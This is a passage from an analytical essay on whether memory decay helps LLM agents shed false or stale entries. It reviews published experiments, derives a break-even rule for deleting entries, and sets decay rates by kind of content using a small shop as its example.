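| Strict | combined | 42.88% (248) | 49.81% (323) | 63.50% (82) |

Deleting memories for disuse shrank the memory stores by 60 to 85 percent and changed accuracy by between +0.15 and −1.5 percentage points. Changes this small could be due to chance, because an accuracy of 30 percent on 2,392 tasks would have a standard error of about 0.9 points if the tasks were independent. The intrusion agent's smaller test would have a larger standard error.

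The rows for the coarse filter matter most for judging whether fading corrects errors, because those stores held many false entries. The health-record agent scored 7.5 points higher with the strict filter than with the coarse one. Disuse deletion left about 1,500 fewer entries in its coarse-filter store but recovered none of that difference.

After disuse deletion, the health-record agent had 379 entries and 30.3 percent accuracy with the coarse filter, compared with 302 entries and 39.0 percent accuracy with the strict one. The driving agent had 426 entries and a 36.4 percent success rate with the coarse filter, compared with 467 entries and a 50.9 percent success rate with the strict one. The number of entries can't explain gaps that large. Most likely, many of the entries that survived under the coarse filter were false.

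One would expect this from how the rule works. An entry the agent hasn't retrieved in 200 tasks hasn't affected any of those 200 answers, so deleting it can help only if the agent would have retrieved it later. The rule never deletes a false entry that the agent retrieves regularly.

### Deleting what leads to bad results

Outcome-based deletion produced larger gains and larger losses. With the strict evaluator, it raised accuracy by 3.8 points for the health records agent, 0.9 for the driving agent and 4.3 for the intrusion agent. With the coarse evaluator, it raised accuracy by 0.7 points for the health records agent but lowered it by 3.0 for the driving agent and 7.6 for the intrusion agent.

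With the coarse evaluator, the intrusion agent's store held 1,115 entries after outcome-based deletion, more than the 1,083 it held with no deletion. The agent also got fewer tasks right, so the minimum number of false entries rose from about 255 to about 378. The evaluator approved more of the agent's answers even though fewer were correct. Xiong and colleagues explain that a language model with little knowledge of the task can misjudge results and delete good examples. Ida wonders whether there is also a loop in which answers that a language model tends to rate well pass the filter, the agent imitates them, and the imitations pass too.

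The gains with the strict evaluator are weak evidence that this rule removes false beliefs, because the strict filter had already kept nearly all wrong answers out of the health-record and intrusion stores. Xiong and colleagues attribute the gains to reducing a different problem, which they call "misaligned experience replay". Some correct entries make poor examples because the old task looks like the new one but needs a different answer. In the health-record tests, the deleted entries were about as similar to the new tasks as the kept ones, but the agent's answers resembled the deleted entries much less.

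The experiments pair a good evaluator with a clean memory store and a poor evaluator with one full of errors. None tests a good evaluator on a store full of errors, which would show how well outcome-based deletion corrects false beliefs. An agent's owner may well face that case, for example after buying a better evaluator for an agent that has been storing memories for a year.

### The combined rule and changing tasks

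The combined rule is harder to interpret because its printed formula doesn't match its results. The formula multiplies the two conditions, so the program should delete an entry only if the agent rarely retrieves it and it has also led to poor results. At any given check, that rule can't delete more than either rule would alone. Yet the combined rule left the smallest store in every case in the table. Ida's slides describe the rule as disuse *or* poor results, which would explain the sizes, and Xiong and colleagues' introduction also reads that way. "Or" is therefore the better choice for anyone trying to reproduce the small stores.

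The difference also affects the one finding in favor of fading. To test what happens when an agent's work changes, Xiong and colleagues sorted the health-record and driving tasks into three clusters of similar tasks and ran them one after another. All the runs that added entries used the strict filter. On health records, the combined rule did better than outcome-based deletion alone, and they infer that disuse deletion can help stabilize performance when tasks shift.

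No run used disuse deletion alone, so this is an inference from two other runs. If the program joined the two deletion conditions with "or", the inference is reasonable, since the combined rule is outcome-based deletion plus disuse deletion. If it used the printed formula, the combined rule deleted fewer entries at each check than outcome-based deletion did, and the same result would support keeping more entries. The driving agent's results add no support, because it did even better with the strict filter and no deletion than it had under the combined rule without a shift in tasks.

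The evidence is steadier for small memory stores. Xiong and colleagues capped the health-record agent at 100 entries. The program deleted unused entries first and then, if the store was still over the limit, the entry with the worst average result. The agent still did much better than with 100 fixed entries. Deleting unused entries first is sensible when space is short, but this doesn't mean that those entries are more likely to be false.

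### The later version is less kind to fading

Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2026) published a revised version of *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* at the ACL, the main conference in computational linguistics. Its abstract puts more emphasis on the quality of what the agent stores, and describes the results of later tasks as "free quality labels" for entries. Ida's slides report this version's figures at second hand, including those for a fourth agent, which predicts the output of a hidden linear function. The right answer is a number that anyone can calculate, so the error in each of this agent's entries can be measured exactly.

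In Ida's figures, disuse deletion with the strict filter had almost no effect on the health-record and driving agents, but it lowered the intrusion agent's score from 85.4 to 80.8 percent and the new agent's from 71.0 to 67.7. The intrusion scores are far above those in the 2025 version, so the two versions must have tested that agent differently, and the figures aren't comparable across versions. Outcome-based deletion also lowered the new agent's score slightly, to 69.8 percent, so deletion doesn't guarantee a gain even when the evaluator knows the right answer.

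The slides also report gains from a better filter. Training GPT-4.1-mini on 300 labeled examples to judge results more accurately raised accuracy from 32.2 to 34.7 percent for health records, from 40.0 to 47.4 for driving and from 68.8 to 79.5 for intrusion. Disuse deletion didn't improve accuracy nearly as much in either version. Labeling 300 examples costs money, as Ida points out, and for some tasks the right answer is hard to determine. But a designer with a limited budget, whose agent's memory is full of mistakes, should probably spend it on a better filter first.

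Neither set of results covers disuse deletion on an agent that stores everything. This is a serious gap for anyone comparing a fading memory with an append-only store, because many simple agents have no filter. The outcome is also hard to predict. More than four-fifths of the health-record agent's unfiltered store was false, so almost any deletion would remove mostly false entries. But the entries the agent kept retrieving would also be mostly false, and disuse deletion could remove some of the 100 correct entries the agent started with.

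### Switching decay off in ScrubJay-MEM

Xiong and colleagues studied records of past tasks, which are more like examples than beliefs. Bhandari and colleagues tested decay on facts that expire, and they also ran their system, ScrubJay-MEM, with decay switched off. Their test has 20 artificial cases, each with 96 entries and 66 questions. The entries range from facts that expire within hours to facts that last for years, and the questions come after delays of up to 60 sessions. A system scores on a question only if it gives the right fact and correctly judges whether that fact still holds.

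ScrubJay-MEM answered 37.1 percent of the questions correctly with decay and 35.8 percent without it, a difference of about one standard error on 1,320 questions. The part of the score that measures whether the system recognized outdated facts was 82.3 percent in both cases. That part is the most relevant for a designer who wants fading to deal with stale entries.

Bhandari and colleagues rest their case for decay on a different measure, the "generalization gap". They take the accuracy after a short delay (3–5 sessions) and a long one (20–25), both of which they used to calibrate the system, and compare it with the accuracy after a delay in between (8–12), which they held back:

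gap = accuracy at short delay + accuracy at long delay − 2 × accuracy at middle delay

The gap was +0.108 with decay and +0.019 without. The ScrubJay-MEM paper interprets a large positive gap as a sign that the system copes well with a delay it hasn't seen, but the printed formula implies the opposite. For example, a system that scores 40 percent at the short and long delays and 30 percent at the middle one has a gap of +0.2. By that formula, ScrubJay-MEM scored 5.4 points lower at the middle delay than its average at the other two, compared with about one point lower without decay. Either the printed formula has the wrong sign or the result counts against decay.

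Even with the sign corrected, the measure would be a weak basis for choosing a memory. The highest gap in the test, +0.181, came from a language model with no access to the entries, and a system that answered at random had a gap of +0.071. Bhandari and colleagues dismiss the language model's gap as an artifact of its low accuracy, 44.4 percent, but ScrubJay-MEM's accuracy was even lower.

The simplest kind of fading applies a single decay rate to every entry. When it was added to an ordinary similarity search, the overall score rose from 37.0 to 37.5 percent and the recognition of outdated facts rose from 73.6 to 74.5 percent. Chance could easily account for both gains.

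Adding age information to the prompt was simpler than fading and worked better. When a language model wrote answers from the retrieved entries alone, it got 62.7 percent right. When the prompt also gave each entry's age and explained how quickly different kinds of information expire, it got 67.2 percent right. Its recognition of outdated facts slipped from 91.5 to 90.7, so the gain came from picking the right fact more often. A designer who already pays for a language model call at each question can easily include the date of each entry as an alternative to fading.

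On another test, made up of questions about the order of events in long stories, ScrubJay-MEM scored 61.6 with a small language model, against 58.9 for Mem0, a popular memory system. With a larger model, an ordinary search system overtook it, 78.7 to 72.8. The systems differ in many ways, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of decay.

The result least favorable to fading is ScrubJay-MEM's poor performance on two sets of questions in which later statements replace earlier ones. Bhandari and colleagues blame decay for suppressing entries that the task required. The system needed to see both the old and new versions of a fact to work out that the old one had been superseded. The same is true of the shop's agent when the supplier's price goes from $84 to $96. If the old entry is still there with its date, the agent can see that the price changed and update anything it had calculated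 from $84.

These findings all concern stale entries. Bhandari and colleagues' test of delays uses a fixed schedule for when each fact expires, and the systems answer questions without writing conclusions back to memory, so the test can't measure how errors compound.

### Planted contradictions in FadeMem

Wei and colleagues came closer to testing false beliefs by planting 4,075 conflicts in the memory of simulated users over 30 days. Some entries contradicted each other, some updated an older entry, and some merely overlapped. They measured how often a system chose the right way to handle the conflict and how often the facts were consistent afterward.

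On contradictions, FadeMem chose correctly 66.2 percent of the time and was consistent afterward 78.0 percent of the time. The figures for Mem0 were 62.3 and 71.4 percent. A store that discards its oldest entries first, the closest system in the test to fading by age alone, was consistent in only 45.2 percent of cases. It had the lowest consistency on all three kinds of conflict. It did best on updates, with 73.1 percent, as one would expect when the older entry is the outdated one.

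At least part of FadeMem's advantage comes from its separate step for contradictions, in which a language model compares each new entry with similar ones. This is only a limited check, because the program assumes the newer entry is right and weakens the older one. If the agent had recorded the candle price correctly in May and misread the invoice in June, the program would weaken the correct entry.

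Wei and colleagues also removed parts of FadeMem one at a time and tested it on LoCoMo, a set of questions about very long conversations. On questions that require several facts, the full system scored 29.4. It scored 22.9 without the comparison of conflicting entries, 19.5 without the separate long-term and short-term layers, and 13.6 without the merging of similar entries. Removing merging therefore had the largest effect. The contribution of fading is unknown because they never removed decay itself, and removing the layers changes how quickly entries fade but doesn't stop them from fading.

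After 30 simulated days, FadeMem kept 82.1 percent of the critical facts, such as users' preferences and constraints, using 55 percent of the storage. Mem0 kept 78.4 percent using 100 percent of the storage. On LoCoMo, a language model that checked facts rated FadeMem consistent 85.9 percent of the time and Mem0 83.6 percent. These are decent results for a smaller store, but they don't show how many of the entries FadeMem forgot were false.

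### Tests that can't detect a corrected error

Other evaluations of fading provide even less evidence about errors. The tests of MemoryBank, Bhardwaj's SuperLocalMemory and Gu and colleagues' framework didn't check whether the entries that faded were false. A fading rule could therefore get a perfect score on any of them and still keep every false entry the agent relies on.

It is more informative to count which entries a rule deletes. *Personalized State-Transition-Aware Memory for Clinical Agents* (2026) does this for a memory of patient information, with labels for which entries are safe to forget and which the agent must never forget. One simple rule deleted archived entries unless their status was "ongoing" or "historical" or they recorded a diagnosis. It deleted 83.4 percent of the entries that were safe to forget, but only 42.3 percent of what it deleted was safe, and it removed 264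 of the 617 entries that the agent was never supposed to forget. The labels describe lasting importance, not truth, and the rule goes by status instead of age. Researchers could test decay the same way by labeling entries as true or false and counting which ones a decay rule deletes, but none of the decay tests described here did that.

Accuracy figures can also miss some of the harm from deletion, because agents can make up for lost information by doing extra work. *The Hidden Costs of Forgetting* (2026) studied coding agents and the running record of a single task, not memory between sessions. When the program waited before deleting parts of that record, the agents solved significantly fewer tasks in only 5 of 42 evaluations, but their runs were significantly longer in 21. When it deleted at once, the figures were 19 and 34. Xiong and colleagues report only accuracy and the size of the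 store, which wouldn't show any extra work their agents did after memories were deleted for disuse.

### What is left for fading alone

These experiments provide no evidence that fading helps with false entries the agent regularly uses, and some evidence that it doesn't. The health-record and driving agents still scored poorly after deleting entries for disuse had shrunk their memory stores to the size of much better ones. The evidence that fading helps with stale entries is only slightly stronger. Discarding the oldest entries first worked better for updates than for contradictions, but less consistently than comparing the entries. ScrubJay-MEM recognized outdated facts equally well with and without decay.

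The agent rarely uses some false entries, like the wrong tax deadline. A single expensive error in a year would hardly change an average over thousands of similar tasks, so that average is a poor way to detect whether fading prevents such mistakes. The experiments with Xiong and colleagues' agents therefore neither show nor rule out this benefit.

The missing experiment would give two copies of an agent the same long run of tasks and have both store everything they do, with a decay rule in only one. Researchers would plant a few errors at the start and trace every later entry that depends on them. Until there are results from a test like this, designers can reasonably delete unused entries to make a store several times smaller, losing between zero and about five points of accuracy, but they would be guessing if they relied on deletion to correct the agent's mistakes.

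## Pricing the true information that fades

A decay rule deletes true entries along with false ones. Whether the rule helps the agent overall depends on how often the deleted entries are true, and on how much losing a true entry hurts the agent's performance compared with keeping a false one. A designer can measure or estimate both.

### Facts the agent needs once a year

How often an agent uses a fact is a poor guide to its value. The shop's agent may need to know about an employee's latex allergy only when it orders gloves, and a tax deadline matters once a year. Hu and colleagues warn that discarding the least recently used entries can remove knowledge that an agent rarely needs but can't decide correctly without. They add that many systems avoid deleting some memories when storage is cheap enough.

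MemoryBank's formula is poorly suited to such facts. With time in days and deletion at a retention of 0.05, as in the earlier example, an entry of strength S lasts about 3S days without a recall, so a new entry lasts about three days. To last 60 days, an entry needs a strength of just over 20, which takes 20 recalls. Remembering a yearly deadline would take 121. An agent that needs a fact every 60 days has no reason to recall it 20 times before the first long gap, so in practice the program deletes it in the first week.

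Irregular needs make this worse. If 60 days is only the average gap and the need is equally likely to arise on any day, it has a 5 percent chance of arising in the first three days, while the entry still exists. Even an entry with 20 recalls has a 35 percent chance of disappearing before its next use. Reducing that chance to 5 percent takes 59 recalls.

Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) measured a similar loss in a different kind of memory in *Will My Assistant Remember My Allergy?* They studied assistants that run on a user's own device and keep the conversation in the model's cache, a numerical record of the text it has processed. When the cache grows too large, a program discards part of it. They wrote 100 conversations in which the user mentions two important facts in passing, such as a drug allergy or an emergency contact, and the assistant needs them at the end. The assistant recalled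 the facts 97 percent of the time with the full cache, but only 0 to 1 percent of the time with a fifth of it, whichever method the program used to choose what to keep.

The reason for the loss also applies to external stores, though a cache isn't one. A typical conversation filled about 161 blocks of cache, so a fifth of it was 32 blocks. About 25 of those automatically went to the start of the conversation and the most recent text, leaving seven for everything in between. The best method ranked the blocks that held the important fact between 16th and 59th, too low for any of those seven places. Recall rose to 43 percent with two-fifths of the cache and to 96.5 percent with four-fifths.

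Two of the methods recalled 83 and 87 percent of the facts when they were given the user's final question before selecting what to keep. A decay rule never has that question, because it deletes entries before anyone asks about them.

### The same entry correct, false and missing

In *StateWise*, Peng, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared the harm from a false memory entry with the harm from a missing one. They gave a coding agent 150 tasks and ran them with one record in its memory correct, corrupted and removed, keeping everything else the same. For example, a record might state whether a branch, a separate line of work on a program's code, is protected against overwriting. If the record wrongly describes the branch as unprotected, the agent may try to overwrite work that the project's rules protect. The agent should carry out an operation in 125 of the tasks and stop in the other 25.

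| State of the record | Correct and safe, all 150 tasks | Correct and safe, 125 tasks that require an operation | Unsafe action, all 150 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 80.7% | 76.8% | 0.0% |
| Corrupted | 38.7% | 27.2% | 42.7% |
| Removed | 45.3% | 35.2% | 9.3% |

Removing a false record made the agent much safer but only slightly more useful. Converted into numbers of tasks, unsafe actions fell from 64 to 14, while correct outcomes rose only from 58 to 68. Most of the tasks that stopped being dangerous became harmless failures instead. (When Peng and colleagues' system replaced the false record with a verified one, 93.3 percent of outcomes were correct.)

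Removing a correct record hurt results far more than removing a false one helped. Without the correct record, correct outcomes fell from 121 to 68, and the agent's unsafe actions rose from 0 to 14.

### A break-even rule for deletion

These three conditions are enough to calculate when deletion pays. Let p be the probability that an entry is true. Let C be the agent's success rate with a correct entry, W its success rate with a false one, and R its success rate with the entry removed. If the agent keeps the entry, its expected success rate is

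p·C + (1 − p)·W

If the program deletes the entry, the success rate is R. Deletion is therefore better when

p < (R − W) / (C − W)

For all 150 tasks, the break-even probability is (45.3 − 38.7) / (80.7 − 38.7), or about 16 percent. For the 125 tasks that require an operation, it is (35.2 − 27.2) / (76.8 − 27.2), also about 16 percent. Deleting an entry therefore helps the agent get more work done only if the entry is more than about five times as likely to be false as true.

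Few entries are that doubtful. If a correctly recorded price has a 2 percent chance of changing each week, its chance of still being right takes about 91 weeks to fall below the 16 percent break-even point. MemoryBank's rule, with the settings above, would delete it after three days without use. An exception is the health-record agent that stored everything in Xiong and colleagues' experiments. Only about 17 percent of its final entries recorded a right answer, so even random deletion might have done little harm if the same break-even point applied to its work.

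The answer changes if the designer cares mainly about safety. If an entry is true with probability p, an agent that keeps it takes an unsafe action with probability 0.427·(1 − p), compared with 0.093 if the program deletes it. Deletion is therefore safer whenever p is below about 78 percent. This includes an entry with an even chance of being true, even though keeping that entry would help the agent finish more tasks.

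To settle the matter, a designer has to decide how bad an unsafe action is. Suppose each one does k times as much harm as a correct outcome does good, on top of the failed task. Using the numbers of tasks, the break-even probability becomes

(10 + 50k) / (63 + 64k)

This gives 16 percent when k is 0, 47 percent when k is 1 and 68 percent when k is 5. The figure never rises above 78 percent, because removing the record also causes some unsafe actions.

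In *When Should LLM Agents Forget?*, Vinayaka (2026) found a similar imbalance on an artificial set of questions about changing facts. The test system labeled each entry as current or outdated and left those labeled outdated out of the prompt. When all the labels were right, omitting these entries raised the accuracy of three models by 18.6 to 23.0 percentage points over showing every entry unlabeled. When about half the labels were wrong, it lowered accuracy by 17.6 to 18.1 points.

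In a separate test with one model, Vinayaka introduced only one kind of labeling error at a time and found that dropping current entries reduced the benefit of filtering more than keeping outdated ones. At an error rate of 20 percent, filtering still gained 18.0 points when the errors kept outdated entries, but only 4.7 when they dropped current ones. At 40 percent, it gained 10.7 points when outdated entries were kept and lost 3.3 when current ones were dropped, although that loss could be due to chance.

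Keeping every entry and labeling the doubtful ones wasn't a safe compromise. When 61 percent of the labels were right, one model scored 11.8 points lower than it did without labels, because the wrong labels misled it. Marking entries as "faded" in the prompt carries the same risk, since the mark means the entry has gone unused, but the model may take it to mean the entry is false.

### What the break-even rule leaves out

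The rule covers one use of one entry. The harm from a false entry can compound while it stays in memory and may far exceed one failed task, which favors deletion. But deletion is permanent, while an entry that stays can be compared with a later invoice. Archiving an entry protects the next task as well as deleting it does, so the rule shows when to hide an entry from the agent but does not justify destroying it.

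It also assumes that deleting the entry removes the information. According to *Can Agents Forget When Asked?* (2026), some memory systems keep copies of the same information in raw conversation, extracted facts and compressed notes, so deleting one copy leaves the others. In the candle example, deleting the false price would leave the order plan, and the agent could work out the same price from it again. The designer would then lose the true entries that fade and gain little from deleting the false ones.

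Averages also don't show whether harm can be undone. Fourteen unsafe actions in 150 tasks may be tolerable if each takes a minute to reverse, but one may be too many if it wipes the only copy of a customer database.

The 16 percent figure comes from one set of coding tasks. Peng and colleagues also ran 32 sequences of four tasks that depended on memory. With no memory, the agent completed none of them correctly. With corrupted memory, it failed every first task and completed 1.0 percent of the later ones. Removing memory was no better than corrupting it, so the break-even probability there is practically zero. A designer should measure C, W and R on the agent's own tasks, and should estimate p by checking a sample of entries of each kind against their sources rather than by using retention, which measures only age and use.

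### Why supporting entries matter

Other entries can limit the damage from an error. In *MemDoctor*, Jiang, Liao and colleagues (2026) planted errors in the memory of an assistant that handles text and images. They altered the records behind a question that the assistant had answered correctly, replayed the rest of the conversation and asked the question again. A distortion replaced the fact with a plausible wrong value, and an omission removed it. For comparison, they ran each case with a harmless edit, usually reordering the sentences.

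| Planted error | Other evidence for the fact | Cases | Wrong answers after the error | Wrong answers after a harmless edit | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distortion | none | 75 | 71% | 3% | +68 |
| Distortion | some | 58 | 12% | 2% | +10 |
| Omission | none | 49 | 61% | 2% | +59 |
| Omission | some | 81 | 9% | 4% | +5 |

When no other evidence was left, a missing fact was nearly as harmful as a wrong one. If omission is treated as deletion, the break-even probability is (68 − 59) / 68, or about 13 percent, close to the 16 percent for coding tasks. When other evidence existed, the same calculation gives 50 percent, but this is based on about seven wrong answers of each kind. A higher figure makes sense, because deleting one record does little harm if another holds the same fact.

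Fading can make the errors that survive it more harmful. Suppose the shop's memory holds both the text of the candle invoice and the agent's mistaken note of $48 a case. The agent reads the note every week and never looks at the invoice again. If entries fade according to the time since they were last used, the invoice fades first, and the memory loses the only entry that could contradict the note.

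In Jiang and colleagues' test, other evidence existed for 44 percent of the distorted facts, and distortions raised wrong answers by 43 points on average. If fading halved the share of facts with other evidence and nothing else changed, the average increase would be about 55 points. This is only an illustration, because the test didn't cover decay, and facts that come up several times in a conversation may differ in other ways from facts that come up once.

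Supporting entries help only if they are independent of the error. The order plan and the note about shelf space don't count, since the agent derived them from the false price. Jiang and colleagues note that when every record gives the same wrong value, a check against memory accepts it. Even with single errors, their assistant found nothing wrong in two-thirds of the distortion cases until someone told it its answer was wrong. Before letting old entries fade, a designer should make sure that the original source of each important fact outlasts the summaries made from it. Most decay rules keep the summaries longer, because agents tend to use them more than the sources.

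### What the agent does without the entry

How much an agent loses by forgetting a fact depends heavily on whether it then admits that it doesn't know, looks the fact up, or makes something up.

Fang, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Route to Remember*, found that wrong answers became more common as memories aged. They trained each user's history into a small set of additional model parameters, then asked questions immediately and again after more sessions. Another language model judged whether each answer was correct, wrong or missing.

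| Sessions since the question first had an answer | Questions | Correct | Wrong | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,438 | 59.9% | 33.0% | 7.1% |
| 20 | 1,052 | 39.0% | 49.8% | 11.2% |
| 60 | 593 | 33.6% | 57.2% | 9.3% |
| 100 | 178 | 32.6% | 51.7% | 15.7% |

By 100 sessions, wrong answers accounted for about two-thirds of the lost accuracy and missing answers for about one-third. The figures for 100 sessions are less certain because only 178 questions were left by then.

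This result comes from memory held in the model's weights and may not carry over to an external store. A program can't look through weights to see that something is missing, but a search of stored text can return nothing relevant, and the model can report that. On questions about things the user had never mentioned, a system that searched stored text was right 89.1 percent of the time, compared with 81.7 percent for memory in weights.

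But a text store doesn't guarantee an honest answer. The same text-search system was right on only 4.7 percent of the unanswerable questions in LoCoMo, the set of questions about long conversations that Wei and colleagues also used. Many searches return the closest entries they can find, however poor the match, and a model may well answer from those.

Zhu and colleagues' assistant behaved much better. In 99 percent of failures where it had lost an important fact, it asked the user for it again. This is safe as long as the user notices the question and answers correctly, but it means the user has to remember the fact.

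An agent can ask about a forgotten fact only if something in the task suggests that it is missing. A request for medicine gives an assistant an obvious reason to ask about allergies, but an order for gloves gives a shop's agent much less reason to ask whether any employee is allergic to latex. Forgetting the latex allergy is therefore more dangerous.

Looking the fact up is the best outcome, and it can turn forgetting into an advantage. If the false candle price fades and the agent asks the supplier, it gets a fresh observation and the correct price of $84. Suppose the agent successfully looks up a deleted fact in a share q of cases and otherwise does as well as it did without the entry. The break-even probability then becomes

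q + (1 − q) × (the break-even probability without lookups)

Starting from 16 percent, this gives 58 percent if half the lookups succeed and 92 percent if nine in ten do. Accounting for the resources each lookup uses would lower these figures somewhat. When a fact is easy to check, a designer can let it fade while it is still probably true.

But the agent has to make the check. Peng and colleagues left a false record in place and told the agent to inspect its workspace and refresh its information. It did so in only 105 of 150 runs. The outcomes were correct 42.0 percent of the time, and the agent took unsafe actions in 15.3 percent of the runs.

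Some facts have no source except memory. In *When Does Memory Help?*, Mishra and Mishra (2026) gave agents tasks in customer support, IT operations and personal assistance. Some tasks depended on a fact from an earlier session, such as a refund the agent had agreed with a customer, and a program checked that neither the new request nor any tool revealed it. In the main tests with GPT-4.1 mini, agents without memory completed none of these tasks, while agents with memory completed 55 to 100 percent of the simple ones that needed one such fact. Agents without memory completed 83 to 100 percent of the tasks that needed nothing from earlier sessions. False entries in memory also lowered success, by up to 25 points in customer support when stale records were added at a rate of 30 percent.

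### Setting the rate by kind of content

A single decay rate can't suit both a delivery time and an allergy. A designer can follow four steps to set a separate rule for each kind of content.

1. Estimate how fast the facts change. The store's own history of replaced entries is one source, as in *Not All Memories Age the Same*, and a check of fifty old entries against the world is another. If every change reliably reaches the agent, overwriting the old entry may be enough. In Mishra and Mishra's tests across three models, memories that rewrote their contents after each session completed 70 to 100 percent of the tasks involving updated facts, compared with 30 to 95 percent for a memory that only searched old records.

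2. Find the longest normal gap between uses. The entry has to outlast that gap, or storing it was pointless. In a rule like MemoryBank's, with a cut-off of 0.05, this means giving the entry a starting strength of at least a third of the gap in days. A fact that the agent needs every 60 days should start just above 20 instead of at 1.

3. Work out what the agent loses without the fact, and how much harm a false version does. This sets the break-even probability. If a loss could injure somebody or do damage that nobody can reverse, the program shouldn't delete the entry automatically at all.

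4. Check whether the agent can look the fact up, what that costs, and whether anything will prompt it to do so. A cheap and dependable lookup justifies a short life. If the agent wouldn't know that a fact was missing, the lookup shouldn't count.

The steps can conflict. A Christmas supplier's price may change as quickly as the candle price, but the agent needs it only once a year. A decay rate slow enough to keep the entry until next December will keep it long after the price has probably changed. The agent should then keep the entry with its date and ask the supplier before ordering.

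The table applies the steps to the shop. The rates of change are assumptions. The four-week limit for candles also assumes that nine in ten lookups succeed, since about 92 percent of recorded prices are still current after four weeks.

| Content | How fast it changes | How often the agent needs it | Cost of losing it | Lookup | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today's delivery time | within hours | today | a missed delivery | call the carrier | delete after a day |
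| Candle price | 2% a week | weekly | a bad order | ask the supplier | ask again four weeks after the last invoice |
| Christmas supplier's price | 2% a week | yearly | a bad order | ask the supplier | keep with its date and ask before ordering |
| Tax deadline | rarely | yearly | a fine | official website, if something prompts the agent | no deletion, with a yearly reminder to check it |
| Shelf's load limit | when the shop replaces the shelf | a few times a year | injury | an employee reads the label | no decay, but replace it with the shelf |
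| Employee's latex allergy | almost never | a few times a year | injury | ask the employee, if something prompts the agent | no decay |

The limit for candle prices should run from the last invoice or the last answer from the supplier, not from the last use.

A language model that sorts entries into these kinds will sometimes get it wrong. Bhandari and colleagues warn about medical facts that a model mislabels as short-lived, and the same warning applies here. An explicit rule that protects every entry mentioning an allergy, a medicine or a safety limit will keep some useless entries, but they take up very little space.

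Protecting an entry from decay also protects any mistake in it. If the agent writes down the wrong employee's name next to the latex allergy, the entry will stay wrong for years, and the agent may buy gloves that hurt somebody. So a person should confirm each permanent entry when the agent writes it, for example by having the employee read it. That would be too much work for thousands of prices, but a small shop may have only a few dozen facts like this.

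## Keeping a record that an error occurred

Memory decay can remove true information about the agent's own mistakes. Suppose the shop's agent checks its candle price against the invoice on April 14 and writes a correction saying that it swapped the digits and a case costs $84, not $48. Its memory now holds the false price, the correction, and a record that it misread this supplier's invoice. A decay rule can remove any of these without the others, and each loss does a different kind of harm.

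### What the shop loses

If the correction fades first, the agent can recover the error from memories derived from it. With the MemoryBank settings from the earlier examples, the new correction lasts three days unless the agent recalls it. The order plan based on $48 lasts fifteen days if the agent has already recalled it four times. From the fourth day on, the agent can work out $48 from the plan, and nothing in memory contradicts it.

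A safeguard against errors can also block corrections. In the framework of Lam and colleagues, a program checks each new entry against a set of protected core facts and rejects it if they conflict. If the $48 price is among the protected facts, the program will reject the $84 correction. Lam and colleagues acknowledge this problem, using the example of a user who has changed address, but leave it unresolved.

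Suppose an agent misreads a supplier's unit price of $84 as $48. Overwriting $48 with $84 corrects the price but removes the evidence that the agent misread the invoice. When the supplier raises the price to $96 in June, the agent may swap the digits again and write $69. Knowing the correct old price doesn't help it read the new invoice, but a note to check this supplier's unit prices against the invoice total would.

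The shop's owner may still need the false entry to undo its effects. She has twenty overpriced cases of candles, a retail price that loses money and a plan to give candles more shelf space. To reverse the right decisions, she has to find out which ones were based on the $48 figure. If no record of the entry remains, she sees a price in the order plan with no source and could easily mistake it for an expired discount.

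The false price should therefore stay out of the agent's context window but remain in the records.

### A correction needs something to work on

*Reclaim Evaluation* (Kwon, 2026) tested whether language models can recover from an error after most of a conversation has dropped out of memory. In one problem, a customer buys seven notebooks at $4 and nine pens at $2, for a total of $46. A planted note gives the cost of the pens as $27 instead of $18, so the model concludes the total is $55. A program then reduces the conversation to a short memory. In a new session, the user tells the model that the pens subtotal is wrong and asks for the correct total.

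When the memory listed the purchases, the small open model Llama 3.1 8B and the much larger Grok 4.3 gave the right total 99 to 100 percent of the time. When it contained only the conclusion of $55, they never did, because the right total of $46 can't be worked out from $55 and a hint about pens.

Grok repeated the wrong total in 57 percent of trials when its memory held only that total, but declined to answer every time when its memory was empty. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 declined in both cases when they could answer in ordinary text. When they had to put a number in a required field, they entered the wrong total from memory in 72 to 100 percent of trials. With an empty memory, they sometimes made up a number, but it never matched the wrong total. An agent that places orders routinely fills in required fields, so a conclusion whose source has faded may do more harm than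 no memory entry at all.

Kwon then linked several steps to see how far one error spreads. At each step, the model learned of one more purchase and reported the running total. A planted subtotal overstated the first purchase by $7. After each step, a program compressed the exchange into a memory of at most 200 characters, and the next step started from that memory alone. One kind of memory kept the running total but not the purchases, and the other did the reverse. At the end, the user pointed out the error and asked for the true final total.

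The table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B (24 chains of each length) and Sonnet 4.6 (16 chains), in that order.

| Purchases in the chain | Wrong totals, memory keeps the total | Recovered after correction, memory keeps the total | Recovered after correction, memory keeps the purchases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 and 0.8 | 12% and 19% | 100% and 100% |
| 2 | 1.5 and 1.4 | 17% and 12% | 88% and 100% |
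| 4 | 3.0 and 3.0 | 8% and 0% | 75% and 69% |
| 8 | 7.3 and 7.0 | 0% and 0% | 0% and 0% |

In the longest chains, one planted error made about seven of the eight totals wrong, including the one where Kwon planted it. Each total is the previous total plus one purchase, so a $7 error carries over to every later step. The late correction recovered the true total in at most 19 percent of chains, because by then the memory held only the total and not the individual purchases.

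Kwon also ran the same chains without the planted error, and the models made no mistakes at any chain length. Repeatedly passing a running total through a short memory therefore did not cause mistakes by itself. The damage required both an error and the loss of the information that could have corrected it.

This experiment tests lossy compression, not decay. The program dropped information to save space, regardless of its age or use, and the figure of seven in eight comes from a task in which every answer contains all the earlier ones. An error would spread less widely in an agent whose decisions depend less on one another. Such an agent could also ask the supplier for the price, which Kwon's models could not do.

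The need for a source does apply to memory decay. If the invoice fades while the order plan survives, the agent has a conclusion and nothing to recalculate it from, just like a model that remembers only $55. The last column of the table shows a case even closer to decay, because once the list of purchases outgrew 200 characters, the program dropped the earliest ones first, as an age-based rule would. At four purchases, the share of recovered totals matched the share of chains whose full list still fit. At eight, no full list fit and no correction worked.

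Memory decay is a harder condition than Kwon's test in one respect, because the model in that test could always see the correction, while an agent with a fading memory has to store it as an entry that can also fade.

Recording both the wrong and the right value can partly make up for a missing source. Kwon's user said where the error was but not how large. If the user had said the first purchase was $7 too high, the model could have subtracted $7 from the final total without seeing any of the purchases. A correction that reads "$84, not $48" similarly lets the owner adjust every order by $36 a case.

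### Making the same mistake twice

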